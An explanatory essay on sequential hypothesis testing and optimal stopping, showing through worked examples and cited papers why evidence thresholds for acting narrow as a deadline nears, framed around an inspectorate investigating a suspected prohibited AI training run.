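# Why Evidence Thresholds Fall as a Deadline Approaches, and What This Means for a Suspected AI Training Run

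## What is an evidence threshold, and why does it stay level without a deadline?

An evidence threshold is the strength of evidence at which acting on a suspicion becomes better than investigating it further. Sequential analysis, a branch of statistics that dates from the 1940s, provides the mathematics for such thresholds. It deals with evidence that arrives piece by piece, where the investigator must decide after each piece whether to stop collecting. The best threshold depends on how much harm mistakes would do, how much time and effort more evidence would take, and how much time is left. It usually falls as a deadline approaches, but it stays level when there is no deadline.

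The running example is a suspected breach of a ban on large AI training runs. In a training run, a developer uses thousands of specialised chips to fit a model to data, often over weeks or months. No international ban exists, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of one. The draft would prohibit any run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22.

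Suppose an inspectorate under such an agreement suspects one facility and receives one report about it every Monday. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight sets of proposals, lists signals the report might contain: satellite and aerial images, electricity consumption, intercepted communications, whistleblowers, interviews, and records of where AI researchers have gone to work. Hardly any of this amounts to proof. For example, a building that uses a lot of power may be serving existing models to customers, which the draft agreement allows. After each report, the inspectorate can act, perhaps by ordering the facility to shut down, drop the matter, or wait for next Monday's report.

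### What one report is worth

The posterior probability, p, is the probability that the violation is real, given all the evidence so far. A new report changes p through its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the violation is real than if it is not.

Say the inspectorate starts at p = 0.20. In odds, that is 0.20 to 0.80, or 1/4. The first report describes a pattern of electricity use that a real run would produce 70% of the time and an innocent facility 30% of the time, so its likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.30 = 7/3. Bayes' rule in its odds form is a single multiplication:

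new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 7/3 = 7/12

Odds of 7 to 12 mean p = 7/19, about 0.37. If the report had found no such pattern, its likelihood ratio would have been 0.30/0.70 = 3/7, and p would have dropped to about 0.10. An incriminating report and an exonerating one of the same quality cancel exactly. If the reports are independent given the truth, the inspectorate can multiply the odds by each new report's likelihood ratio every week, and p summarizes all the evidence it needs from the file.

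### The threshold when no more evidence can come

Now suppose that this was the last report there will ever be. The inspectorate can make two kinds of error. It can act against an innocent facility (a false alarm), or it can drop a real violation (a miss). Let A be the cost of acting wrongly and B the benefit of stopping a real violation, and count dropping the matter as zero. Acting then brings B with probability p and costs A with probability 1 − p, so the expected gain is

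pB − (1 − p)A

which is positive exactly when p is greater than A/(A+B). This is the one-shot threshold. If the two stakes are equal, it is 0.50. If a wrongful shutdown costs three times what a rightful one gains, A = 3B and the threshold is 0.75. Where the danger from a real run dwarfs the cost of a mistake, at B = 9A for instance, it is only 0.10, and the inspectorate at p = 0.37 should already act. Two officials can therefore agree on every fact in the file and still disagree about whether it is enough. They disagree about A/B.

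### Buying more reports

The inspectorate can usually gather more evidence instead. Suppose each further report brings a fixed loss c, which covers staff time, strained relations and whatever else a week of suspicion uses up, and that there is no limit on the number of weeks.

The theory of this situation grew out of weapons testing. During the Second World War, a US Navy captain complained to the statistician W. Allen Wallis that firing a fixed number of rounds to compare two projectiles was wasteful, since a seasoned officer could often tell the answer long before the last round. Wallis and Milton Friedman could not solve the problem and took it to Abraham Wald. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) sets out his solution, the sequential probability ratio test. A sequential test is any procedure that, after each new piece of evidence, either decides between two hypotheses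 or collects more. Wald's version keeps a running product of the likelihood ratios. It accepts one hypothesis if the product rises to an upper limit, accepts the other if it falls to a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation.

The limits depend on the error rates that the tester will tolerate. Dörpinghaus, Neri and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Optimality of Sequential Decision-Making*, give the standard approximations, which are (1 − miss rate)/(false-alarm rate) for the upper limit and (miss rate)/(1 − false-alarm rate) for the lower. An inspectorate that accepts 5% false alarms and 10% misses would act when the product reached 0.90/0.05 = 18 and drop the matter when it fell to 0.10/0.95, about 0.105. If each report is worth 7/3 or 3/7, like the one above, the inspectorate would act once incriminating reports outnumbered exonerating ones by four and drop the matter once they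 trailed by three.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as this test's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The difference can be large. Suppose the inspectorate starts at even odds and stops as soon as one hypothesis leads by two reports. It is wrong 15.5% of the time and needs 3.4 reports on average. If it instead always collects five reports and goes with the majority, it is wrong 16.3% of the time.

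Wald's test takes the error rates as given. An inspectorate would more naturally start from costs and ask which error rates are worth paying for. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, solved that version. Write V(p) for the expected cost of the best plan from probability p onwards. Acting now costs A(1 − p), the chance of a false alarm times its price. Dropping the matter costs Bp, the benefit forgone if the violation was real. Waiting costs c, plus whatever the best plan costs once next Monday's report has moved p to some new value p′. The inspectorate picks the cheapest:

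V(p) = min { A(1 − p), Bp, c + E[V(p′)] }

E is the average over the possible reports, each weighted by its probability at the current p. The formula is known as a Bellman equation. V appears on both sides because the best choice today depends on making the best choice next week.

Near p = 1, a further report is not worth waiting for. If A is 1 and a report adds a loss of 0.05, then at p = 0.96 even perfect information would reduce the expected loss by only 0.04. The same holds near p = 0. In between, waiting can be best, and it is best over a single unbroken range of p. Ekström and Wang (2021), in *Bayesian sequential composite hypothesis testing in discrete time*, trace this to the fact that V is concave (its graph never bends upwards). There are therefore two cut-offs. It is best to act now at or above the acting threshold, to drop the suspicion now at or below the dismissal threshold,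 and to wait in the region between them, called the waiting region.

Solving the equation for reports that are right 70% of the time and cost 0.05 of B each gives these values:

| Stakes | Dismissal threshold | One-shot threshold | Acting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = B | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| A = 3B | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

In both rows, the chance to gather more evidence raises the threshold for acting well above the one-shot threshold. Suppose A = B = 1 and an inspectorate is at p = 0.70, where acting now has an expected loss of 0.30. If it gathers exactly one more report and then decides, an incriminating report raises p to 0.84, and an exonerating one lowers it to 0.50, where acting and dropping the case are equally bad. The expected loss from error, averaged over the two outcomes, is still 0.30, and the report adds 0.05, for a total of 0.35. The table still puts 0.70 inside the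 waiting region because an inspectorate that falls back to 0.50 can keep gathering reports, which lowers the expected loss from waiting to 0.28. These later reports justify the delay, and a deadline takes them away.

The threshold also depends on what each report costs. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) treats the case in which every report is right with the same known probability and both errors cost the same. Starting from even odds, the best rule is to stop when one side leads by a fixed number of reports, and the paper's formulas give that number for any cost per report. If reports are right 70% of the time and an error costs 1, the best lead is two when a report costs between about 0.03 and 0.06, and three when it costs between about 0.014 and 0.03. If a report costs more than 0.20, the inspectorate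 should buy none and decide on what it has.

### Why the thresholds do not move

The Bellman equation does not include the date. Suppose one inspectorate has p at 0.70 in week 3, and another, after a long run of contradictory reports, has p at 0.70 in week 30. For both, the next report costs c, and its possible contents have the same probabilities, because those depend only on p and on how reliable the reports are. Both have an unlimited number of Mondays ahead, and neither can recover the money it has already spent. They therefore face the same problem, and a threshold that was right in week 3 is still right in week 30.

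Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, consider a decision-maker whose evidence is still evenly balanced after a long time. If there are only two possible states of the world, a known distance apart, the decision-maker treats the balance as noise and "essentially starts from anew". Pabbaraju and his co-authors' rule has the same property, since a lead of two counts the same at 2–0 as at 16–14. The result also holds in *Sequential Hypothesis Test with Online Usage-Constrained Sensor Selection* (2016), where the tester chooses which sensor to consult at each step. Without a time limit, both the thresholds and the best choice of sensor depend only on the current probability.

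### Early and late decisions are equally accurate

When the threshold is level, a decision's reliability doesn't depend on how long the investigation took, which an outsider could check. An inspectorate that starts at even odds and acts on a lead of two always acts at p = 0.84. It needs only two reports in the quickest cases and ten or more in roughly one case in thirty, but it is right 84% of the time in both groups.

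Fudenberg and colleagues prove this for evidence that arrives as a continuous noisy stream. They show that accuracy is unrelated to decision time exactly when the threshold is constant, and that later decisions are less accurate exactly when it falls. Dörpinghaus and colleagues use the same idea to test whether a decision-maker uses its evidence optimally when nobody can inspect its workings. If it does, the time it took to decide adds no information about the truth once its verdict is known. For evidence that comes in chunks, the equality is only approximate, because a strong report can carry p far past the threshold while a weak one barely reaches it.

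Stopping as soon as the inspectorate likes what it sees does not bias the verdict for someone who updates by Bayes' rule. Parmigiani (2012) explains why in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*. The stopping rule depends only on reports already in hand, so it contributes the same factor to the probability of the file under both hypotheses. That factor cancels from the likelihood ratio, so a p of 0.84 means the same thing regardless of why the inspectorate stopped there.

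### What the result assumes

Level thresholds need four conditions, and a real inspectorate would meet none of them perfectly.

Its reports would not be independent. An informant who lies one week will probably lie the next, and two images from one satellite share the same blind spots. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) notes that without independence, a test with two thresholds on the likelihood ratio is generally no longer the best. The loss can be small. In an example with correlated observations, *A Linear Programming Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2015) finds that the best test needs 7.45 observations on average, while the best test with constant thresholds needs 7.73, under 4% more. But the correlation in that example is mild and well understood. A lying informant is a worse problem, because ten of his reports may be worth little more than one.

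For its threshold to stay level, the inspectorate would also have to know how informative its reports are. In a second model, Fudenberg and his co-authors let the decision-maker be unsure how much better one option is than the other. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, that suggests the difference is small and hardly worth studying further, so the threshold falls even without a deadline. An inspectorate that does not know how good its sources are may be in a similar position, since thirty inconclusive reports suggest that the next will be inconclusive too. Ekström and Wang find more generally that when the unknown quantity can take more than two values, the thresholds can change over time, and that in a large class of cases the range of beliefs at which it is best to keep waiting never widens.

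The cost of waiting must stay constant as well. This condition matters because Fudenberg and his co-authors also show that almost any pattern of thresholds over time is optimal for some schedule of costs. Someone who sees a threshold fall therefore cannot infer a mistake without knowing what each week of delay cost.

Finally, the reports must be able to continue indefinitely. Of the assumptions, this one fails most clearly for a suspected training run, because the run will finish, and after that no report can help to stop it.

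## Why do the thresholds move together as a fixed deadline approaches?

Suppose the inspectorate knows the date the suspected run would finish, so a fixed number of Monday reports will arrive before then. After the last one, the inspectorate must either order a shutdown, which takes effect at once, or drop the matter. The reports are still independent and equally reliable, and each still costs c. Neither the harm from a false alarm nor the harm from a miss changes from week to week. A real authority would rarely know the date so exactly, and some papers, including *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025), treat the deadline as random.

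With a deadline, the Bellman equation that Blackwell and colleagues solved needs a second variable, the number of reports still to come. Write V(p, n) for the expected cost of the best plan when the probability is p and n reports are left:

V(p, n) = min { A(1 − p), Bp, c + E[V(p′, n − 1)] }

This version is easier to solve than the one without a deadline, where the same unknown V appeared on both sides of the equation. Here the value with n reports left depends only on the value with n − 1 left. With none left, waiting is impossible, so V(p, 0) is the smaller of A(1 − p) and Bp. The calculation can therefore start at the deadline and work back one week at a time, a method called backward induction. *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?* (Rust, 2018) credits Richard Bellman with coining the term "dynamic programming" for this method in 1950 and lists Wald's sequential tests among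 its earliest applications.

### From the last Monday backwards

Take reports that are right 70% of the time and cost 0.05 each, and let either error cost 1.

With no report left, acting has an expected loss of 1 − p and dropping the matter has an expected loss of p. The inspectorate should therefore act if p is above 0.50 and drop the matter if p is below it, which leaves no waiting region.

One week earlier, one report is still to come. If p is between 0.30 and 0.70, an incriminating report would bring it to 0.50 or more, and the inspectorate would act. An exonerating report would bring it to 0.50 or less, and the inspectorate would drop the matter. The report is wrong 30% of the time whichever hypothesis is true, so waiting has an expected loss of 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 throughout that range. Acting at once has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is less than 0.35 when p is above 0.65. Dropping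 the matter has an expected loss of p, which is less than 0.35 when p is below 0.35. Outside the range from 0.30 to 0.70, one report could not change the decision, so waiting would add to the expected loss without any benefit. With one report left, the thresholds are therefore 0.35 and 0.65.

With two reports left, consider a p somewhat above 0.65. An incriminating report would settle the case, and the inspectorate would act. This would be a mistake if the facility was innocent, and the chance of an innocent facility producing an incriminating report is 0.30(1 − p). An exonerating report has probability 0.70 − 0.40p and would bring p back towards the middle, where the inspectorate would wait for the last report. The previous step put the cost of that at 0.35. The total cost of waiting is

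0.05 + 0.30(1 − p) + 0.35(0.70 − 0.40p) = 0.595 − 0.44p

and acting at once costs 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 0.405/0.56, or about 0.723. Since the example is symmetrical, the dismissal threshold is about 0.277.

An inspectorate at p = 0.70 should therefore wait if two reports are still to come, because the expected loss is 0.287 from waiting and 0.30 from acting. If only one report is still to come, the expected loss from waiting is 0.35, so the inspectorate should act. The decision can differ in this way even when the file, the facility and the stakes are the same.

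The same arithmetic applies to unequal stakes. The table below shows the waiting region, from the dismissal threshold to the acting threshold, when obtaining a report means losing 0.05 of the smaller stake.

| Reports left | A = B | A = 3B | B = 9A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 0.26 to 0.74 | 0.33 to 0.92 | 0.03 to 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.39 to 0.91 | 0.03 to 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.45 to 0.90 | 0.03 to 0.32 |
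| 1 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.59 to 0.85 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

In every column, the threshold for acting falls and the threshold for dismissal rises as fewer reports remain. With equal stakes and p at 0.30, the inspectorate should keep the file open while two reports are still to come, but close it when only one is left. A deadline therefore hastens dismissal as well as action, provided that the authority is free to close a file.

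The thresholds meet at A/(A+B) because the decision on the last day is the one-shot decision, and the acting threshold never falls below that value. Even if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, an inspectorate with p at 0.05 should drop the case on the last day. The meeting point is 0.50 only when the two errors are equally bad, and otherwise the final decision can look strange. If A = 3B and p is 0.70, the inspectorate should wait while any report is left, then drop the case even though it is more likely real than not. If B = 9A and p is 0.15, it should wait while one report is left, then shut down the facility even though it is 85% likely to be innocent.

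The stakes also determine which threshold moves further. When a false alarm is the worse error (A = 3B), the acting threshold falls from 0.92 to 0.75, while the dismissal threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.75. When a miss is much worse (B = 9A), almost all the movement is in the acting threshold, which falls from 0.58 to 0.10. So "the threshold falls near a deadline" is a good summary for an authority that mainly fears a miss. If the authority mainly fears a false alarm, the deadline's larger effect is to make it drop suspicions it would otherwise have pursued.

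### Why more time never narrows the waiting region

The table covers three sets of stakes and one kind of report, but the general result holds for any stakes, any price and any quality of report. The argument for it needs very little mathematics.

An inspectorate with five reports to come can copy any plan available to one with the same p and four reports to come, and ignore the fifth report. It can therefore always do at least as well, so V(p, 5) is never greater than V(p, 4). Mahajan (2013) notes in a set of lecture slides, *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, that the set of strategies grows with the horizon.

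Waiting for the next report adds c to the expected loss of both inspectorates, and the report moves p in the same way for both. Afterwards, one has four reports left and the other has three. By the copying argument, the one with four is at least as well off at every new value of p, so it is at least as well off on average. Its expected loss from waiting is therefore no higher than the other's. Acting leads to the same expected loss for both, and so does dropping the matter. So at any value of p where the inspectorate with less time should wait, the one with more time should wait too.

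The waiting regions are therefore nested, with the region for four reports inside the region for five, the region for three inside the region for four, and so on. A single inspectorate moves from the outer regions to the inner ones as the weeks pass, so its acting threshold can only fall or stay the same, and its dismissal threshold can only rise or stay the same.

Mahajan also proves the result by backward induction. He assigns an infinite loss to waiting when no reports are left. With one report left, waiting becomes a usable third option alongside the existing two, so the loss from the best choice cannot rise. Averaging over the possible reports preserves this inequality, so if it holds in one week, it also holds in the week before.

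The thresholds can stay level for a week, as in the equal-stakes column, where they are the same with three reports left as with two. An exonerating report lowers p from the threshold of 0.723 to 0.53. The next report either raises it back to 0.723 or lowers it to 0.32, and with one report left, both values are outside the waiting region. An inspectorate that starts at the threshold would never use the third report, so having it doesn't change the threshold. With four reports left, the threshold is higher, at 0.735.

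Mahajan's later lecture notes, *Sequential hypothesis testing* (2023), extend the proof to more than two hypotheses. This matters because the draft agreement distinguishes between prohibited runs, smaller runs that need approval, and computing that is allowed without approval. An inspectorate could have a separate verdict for each. Each verdict has a set of beliefs at which it is best to stop and announce it, and that set never shrinks as the deadline approaches.

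*Optimal Stopping*, another set of lecture notes, applies the same argument outside hypothesis testing, to a seller who collects offers and can accept the best one so far at any time. Having fewer periods left can never make the seller better off, so the range of offers worth accepting cannot shrink as the deadline approaches. In this problem, the range stays the same until the last period, when any offer is worth accepting. Before then, the seller should accept the best offer so far if it is at least as good as the expected result of waiting for exactly one more, which gives the same cut-off in every period.

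The copying argument works for any two inspectorates that face the same future reports when one has to stop sooner. It applies to a single inspectorate in two different weeks only if next week's report is as informative as this week's and costs the same to obtain, and errors do the same harm in both weeks.

### How early the thresholds start to move

In the equal-stakes example, the deadline hardly affects the acting threshold until the last two weeks. With four reports to come, the threshold is 0.735, compared with 0.739 when there is no deadline. It then falls to 0.72, 0.65 and finally 0.50. Nearly all the value of waiting comes from the first report. An inspectorate that starts at even odds has an expected total loss of 0.50 if it gets no report, 0.35 if it can have one or two, 0.337 if it can have three, and 0.328 if there is no limit.

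A distant deadline has little effect here because most investigations would end before it arrived. With no deadline, the best rule needs only 3.4 reports on average, starting from even odds. *Sequential hypothesis testing* gives a simple upper limit for such cases. The average number of further reports cannot exceed the expected loss from deciding now divided by the loss each report adds, because otherwise the reports alone would add more loss than an immediate decision. At even odds the limit is 0.50/0.05, or ten reports.

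When reports are weaker and cheaper, the deadline affects the acting threshold much earlier. Suppose that reports are right only 60% of the time and each costs 0.01. The threshold is then 0.59 with one report left, 0.66 with two and 0.71 with three, while without a deadline it lies between 0.77 and 0.84. Three weeks before the deadline, it is therefore still well below its no-deadline level. Starting from even odds, the best rule without a deadline now takes 13 reports on average, and more than a third of investigations last beyond the twelfth report, compared with fewer than one in a hundred with the better reports. An inspectorate with good reports can therefore almost ignore a deadline twelve weeks away, but one that has to build its case from many weak reports cannot.

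### Evidence that arrives as a stream

Weekly reports arrive one at a time, so the thresholds change in steps. Other evidence, such as a meter reading of a building's electricity use, is closer to a continuous stream. The standard model for the noise in such a stream is the Wiener process, a continuous random path that starts at zero. Its change over any period is independent of everything that happened before and follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance equal to the length of the period. In the testing problem, the inspectorate watches a total made up of this noise and a steady drift, whose rate depends on whether the violation is real. Over a short period the total reflects mostly noise, but over a long one the drift becomes clear.

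Gapeev and Peskir (2004), in *The Wiener sequential testing problem with finite horizon*, solved this problem for a fixed deadline. They showed that the waiting region at each moment lies between two continuous curves, with the acting threshold above and the dismissal threshold below. The curves move together and meet at the one-shot threshold when the deadline arrives.

The thresholds do not meet before the deadline, however expensive the evidence is. Ekström and Vaicenavicius (2018) prove in *Bayesian Sequential Testing of the Drift of a Brownian Motion* that with equal stakes and p at 0.50, it is always worth watching for a little longer. Over a very short time ε, p typically moves by an amount proportional to √ε, which reduces the expected error by an amount of the same order. The cost of watching is proportional to ε, which is much smaller than √ε when ε is small enough. This argument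 does not apply to weekly reports, because an inspectorate cannot buy part of a report.

Inside the waiting region, the expected cost V satisfies an equation that balances these forces at each instant. If s measures how clearly the drift stands out from the noise, then

c + ∂V/∂t = −½ s² p²(1 − p)² ∂²V/∂p²

The right-hand side is the rate at which learning reduces the expected loss, which is positive because V is concave in p. The left-hand side contains the two losses that learning must offset, one from watching (c) and one from having a little less time afterwards (∂V/∂t).

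Without a deadline, the second term on the left disappears. The equation then involves only p, and we can solve it on paper once we find the two thresholds, which are fixed numbers. With a deadline, V also depends on time, and the equation holds only between two unknown threshold curves. Mathematicians call this a free-boundary problem. Ekström and Vaicenavicius remark that most such problems have no explicit solution when they involve time.

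Gapeev and Peskir instead characterize the curves with two integral equations, one for each curve. The equations compare two plans for an inspectorate whose p is exactly on a threshold. Under the first plan, it decides now. Under the second, which is hypothetical, it watches the evidence until the deadline and decides only then, but watching adds to its loss only while p is between the two curves. The two plans must have the same expected loss at every moment and on both curves.

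The plan lets evidence continue, free of charge, after p has left the waiting region. The expected future value of p is its present value, and the cost of acting, A(1 − p), is linear in p. The free evidence therefore does not change the expected cost of acting unless p crosses back over the curve, at which point the plan's payments resume.

The same calculation applies to the weekly example. At p = 0.723 with two reports left, acting now has an expected loss of 0.277. If the inspectorate read both reports before deciding, it would be wrong with probability 0.206. It would always need the first report, but it would need the second only if the first exonerated the facility, which has a probability of 0.41. At 0.05 per report, the reports add an expected 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.071, so waiting also has an expected loss of 0.206 + 0.071 = 0.277.

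The time that p spends between the curves depends on both of them, so neither equation can be solved without the other. It also depends on the whole course of the curves from now until the deadline, so no simple formula gives today's threshold in terms of today's date. A computer can still find the curves by dividing the time into small steps and working back from the deadline, where both curves equal A/(A+B), solving for two numbers at each step. Gapeev and Peskir proved that the equations have only one solution, so a pair of curves that satisfies them is the right one.

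Ekström and Vaicenavicius extend the analysis, with equal stakes, to an investigator who does not know how strong the drift would be. They also prove that the curves widen towards the no-deadline thresholds as the deadline moves further away, as the rows of the table do. As in Fudenberg and his co-authors' second model, the waiting region narrows over time even without a deadline, because p responds less and less to new evidence. Ekström and Vaicenavicius found no easy intuition for this weakening response. A drift close to zero makes learning slow, but it might also make p more sensitive, since a small change in the evidence could move the estimate across zero. They prove that the slow learning has the larger effect. Their result still holds if the penalty for watching rises over time, but it depends on the penalty for an error. If a mistake carries a larger penalty when the drift is large,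 for instance, the boundaries need not move steadily in one direction when plotted against the observed total.

### Several suspects and one inspection team

For a single facility, backward induction takes a computer almost no time because it only has to track p and the number of weeks left. The problem is harder for an inspectorate with several suspected facilities and only one team. It must also decide which facility to investigate next, and each week spent on one leaves less time for the others.

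Ferrari, Zhao and Scaglione (2017), in *Utility Maximizing Sequential Sensing Over a Finite Horizon*, study a problem of this kind in radio engineering. A device looks for idle channels to transmit on, can listen to only one channel at a time and has a limited number of time slots. Using an idle channel earns a reward in every remaining slot, and using a busy one incurs a penalty in each. Each channel has two thresholds that change over time. When the device stops listening to a channel, it should use the channel if the channel's probability of being idle exceeds penalty/(penalty + reward), which is the one-shot threshold. The total reward and total penalty shrink in proportion as the slots run out, so this ratio stays the same.

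But the thresholds for one channel also depend on which other channels are still undecided, and the authors conclude that computing the best plan is generally intractable. They instead use approximate thresholds and a simple ranking of which channel to listen to next. In simulations, this method came close to the best possible performance. With very many slots, they expect it to have no significant advantage over simpler strategies, just as a distant deadline hardly matters to an inspectorate with good reports.

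The computing time can grow exponentially with the number of quantities the calculation has to track, a problem Bellman named the curse of dimensionality. Rust recommends splitting a large problem into small ones where this is a fair approximation. He describes a steel company whose inventory problem would have had 18,000 dimensions as a whole but could be approximated as about 9,000 two-dimensional problems. An inspectorate could similarly calculate thresholds for each facility separately and use a simple rule to divide its team's time among the facilities.

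## What if the deadline is uncertain, and when can the threshold rise?

Until now the inspectorate has known how many reports were still to come. A real inspectorate would know, at best, how likely the deadline is to arrive in each coming week. Its acting threshold usually still falls over time, but this depends on how that likelihood changes from week to week and on what happens if the deadline arrives before a verdict.

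Suppose the inspectors work with the permission of a host government, which may withdraw it on any Monday before that day's report arrives. If it does, the investigation ends without a verdict. Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, analysed this kind of problem. They set the cost of a wrong verdict at 1 and added up three losses:

loss = 1 if the verdict is wrong + c for each week that passes + d if the deadline comes before a verdict

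We assume that the inspectorate knows the probability of each possible date, notices at once when the deadline arrives, and learns nothing about the facility from its timing. The last assumption fails for a training run, because a run has a finishing date only if it exists. *Grab It Before It's Gone* and *Stopping problems with an unknown state* (2022) study deadlines that, like this one, depend on the truth.

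Let h be the probability that the deadline arrives in the coming week, given that it has not arrived yet. For a training run, this corresponds to the weekly completion risk. Since nobody knows how many reports are left, the Bellman equation now counts the weeks that have passed, t:

V(p, t) = min { 1 − p, p, c + hd + (1 − h) E[V(p′, t + 1)] }

The third option is to wait. Waiting brings a certain loss of c and, with probability h, a further loss of d. With probability 1 − h, the investigation continues and the inspectorate reads another report.

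Uncertainty about the date can matter a great deal even when the average date stays the same. Take reports that are right 70% of the time and cost 0.05 each, and let d = 1, so that failing to reach a verdict is as bad as reaching the wrong one. If the government will certainly end the inspection on the third Monday from now, two reports will arrive in time, and the acting threshold is 0.72. If the inspection is equally likely to end on any of the next five Mondays, the average is still the third, but the risk for the coming week is 20%. One more report then brings the expected loss to

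0.05 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.49

for any p between 0.30 and 0.70. Waiting is therefore best only between 0.49 and 0.51. An inspectorate at p = 0.60 should wait if it knows the date and act if it does not.

### Why the waiting region still shrinks

Frazier and Yu prove that the waiting region in any week is either an unbroken range or empty, and that it never includes a value of p that it excluded the week before. They assume that h never falls over time and that d is at least 0.5.

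The waiting region is unbroken for the same reason as in Wald's problem. The expected loss from waiting is concave in p, and at p = 0 and p = 1 it is higher than the expected loss from deciding, because there is nothing left to learn. The expected loss from deciding rises in a straight line to a peak at p = 0.50, then falls in a straight line. A concave curve that starts and ends above those two lines either crosses them twice, with the waiting region between the crossings, or never goes below them.

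The proof that the region shrinks extends the copying argument for fixed deadlines. An inspectorate in week 5 can copy the plan of one in week 6 with the same p, carrying out each step a week earlier. It will read equally good reports, make the same errors and incur the same c. The plans differ only in the risk of interruption, and since h never falls, the copy is at least as likely to avoid interruption at each step. Avoiding interruption is never a disadvantage if d is at least 0.5, because an inspectorate that can still act can choose the likelier verdict, with an expected loss of at most 0.5. The expected loss from waiting is therefore no higher in week 5 than in week 6. The expected loss from deciding immediately is the same in both weeks, so at any p where waiting is best in week 6, it is also best in week 5.

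Many familiar distributions satisfy the condition on h. Frazier and Yu list the normal, uniform and exponential, and show that any distribution with a log-concave density (one whose logarithm never bends upwards) satisfies it too. A fixed deadline also qualifies, since h is zero until the last week and 100% in that week.

### A constant risk keeps the thresholds level

If h stays the same from week to week, which the theorem allows, the thresholds do not move. *Reward-Rate Maximization in Sequential Identification under a Stochastic Deadline* (Dayanik and Yu, 2013) studies this case with any number of hypotheses and finds that the best rule does not depend on the date. An investigation that has lasted 30 weeks faces the same risk in each coming week as one that has just begun, so the time already spent does not matter, just as it would not if there were no deadline.

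The level of the thresholds does depend on the size of the risk. These are the waiting regions for the weekly example, when the risk is the same every week:

| Weekly risk of the deadline | Waiting region |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 to 0.74 |
| 2% | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| 5% | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 20% | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Above 21% | None |

Even a constant weekly risk of 5% removes about half of the waiting region. But an inspectorate has reason to lower its threshold over time only if the risk grows.

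This case also reveals a slip in Frazier and Yu's paper. They state that the waiting region must eventually vanish whenever the deadline is certain to arrive sooner or later. In their proof, they assume that the risk for the next step approaches 100%, which is true if the deadline has a latest possible date. A deadline with a 2% risk every week is also certain to arrive eventually, but its risk never grows, and the table shows that the region stays open. The region closes when the risk grows large enough, which in this example means more than 21% a week.

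Dayanik and Yu also include a fixed delay between the decision and when it takes effect, which corresponds to the inspectorate's response time. If the deadline arrives during the delay, the decision has no effect. With a weekly risk of 10% and a response time of two weeks, a decision has an 81% chance of taking effect. Under a constant risk, the inspectorate should still use the same evidence threshold as it would without the delay, provided that the weekly cost c also applies during the delay. The delay multiplies the difference between acting now and waiting by 0.81 at every p, so it does not change which is better.

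### How an uncertain deadline moves the thresholds

Frazier and Yu computed the best thresholds for a case with much weaker evidence. Each report is right 55% of the time and adds a loss of 0.001. Missing the deadline adds a loss of 2, twice the loss from an error. The deadline follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 40 steps and a standard deviation of 1. This distribution excludes negative times and here looks much like a bell curve. Frazier and Yu worked backwards from step 60 on a grid of 1,000 values of p, then simulated a million investigations for each setting.

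Without a deadline, an inspectorate that starts at even odds should keep collecting reports until one side leads by about thirteen, where p is 0.93. This would take 112 reports on average, and most investigations would run past step 40. With the deadline, the thresholds move smoothly toward each other as the date approaches. If the date is known exactly and only one more report can arrive in time, the inspectorate should wait for it only when p is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

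When Frazier and Yu made the date less certain and kept the same average, the thresholds moved closer together and met sooner. A simple calculation gives the point at which they meet. At p = 0.50, one more report reduces the chance of error from 0.50 to 0.45. If the risk for the next step is h, the report is worth waiting for only if

0.001 + 2h + 0.45(1 − h) < 0.50

which requires h to be below about 3.2%. When the standard deviation is 1, the risk first exceeds this level after step 37. When it is 5, that happens after step 32. An inspectorate that is unsure of the date must therefore finish well before the average date, because the deadline is already a serious threat by then.

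An earlier average date moves the whole pattern earlier. A higher cost of delay narrows the waiting region, as it does when there is no deadline. (The paper's closing discussion has this effect backwards, but its graph clearly shows the narrowing.) A higher penalty for missing the deadline also brings the thresholds together sooner, but only slightly. If the penalty rises from 2 to 1,000, the highest tolerable risk drops from 3.2% to about 0.005%, but the last step at which waiting makes sense only moves from 37 to 35. The chance of a very early deadline shrinks almost exponentially with each step away from the average, so stopping two steps earlier is enough to offset a penalty 500 times as large. For an authority that has a good idea of the date, the exact penalty hardly affects when it should stop, and the spread of possible dates matters much more.

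Frazier and Yu were thinking of laboratory subjects, who judge time imprecisely even when the experimenter sets an exact limit. Their model predicts that people with a poorer sense of time will answer sooner and make more mistakes.

### When the risk falls over time

The theorem can fail if the deadline is likely to arrive either soon or much later. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the host government will withdraw its permission after a vote in parliament next Monday. If it doesn't, the inspectors can stay as long as they like. The waiting region runs from 0.38 to 0.62 this week, and widens to 0.26 to 0.74 after the vote if the inspectors are allowed to stay.

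An inspectorate that starts at even odds should wait for the next report. If the vote goes well and the report is incriminating, p rises to 0.70. That would have been enough to act before the vote, but the threshold has risen because the most dangerous week is over, so it is now better to wait.

A suspected training run could produce the same pattern. A developer might be doing a short run due to finish this month, or a much longer one that will last until the autumn. If outsiders could tell that the run had not finished by the end of the month, they would conclude that it was more likely to be the long one, and the risk for the coming week would drop.

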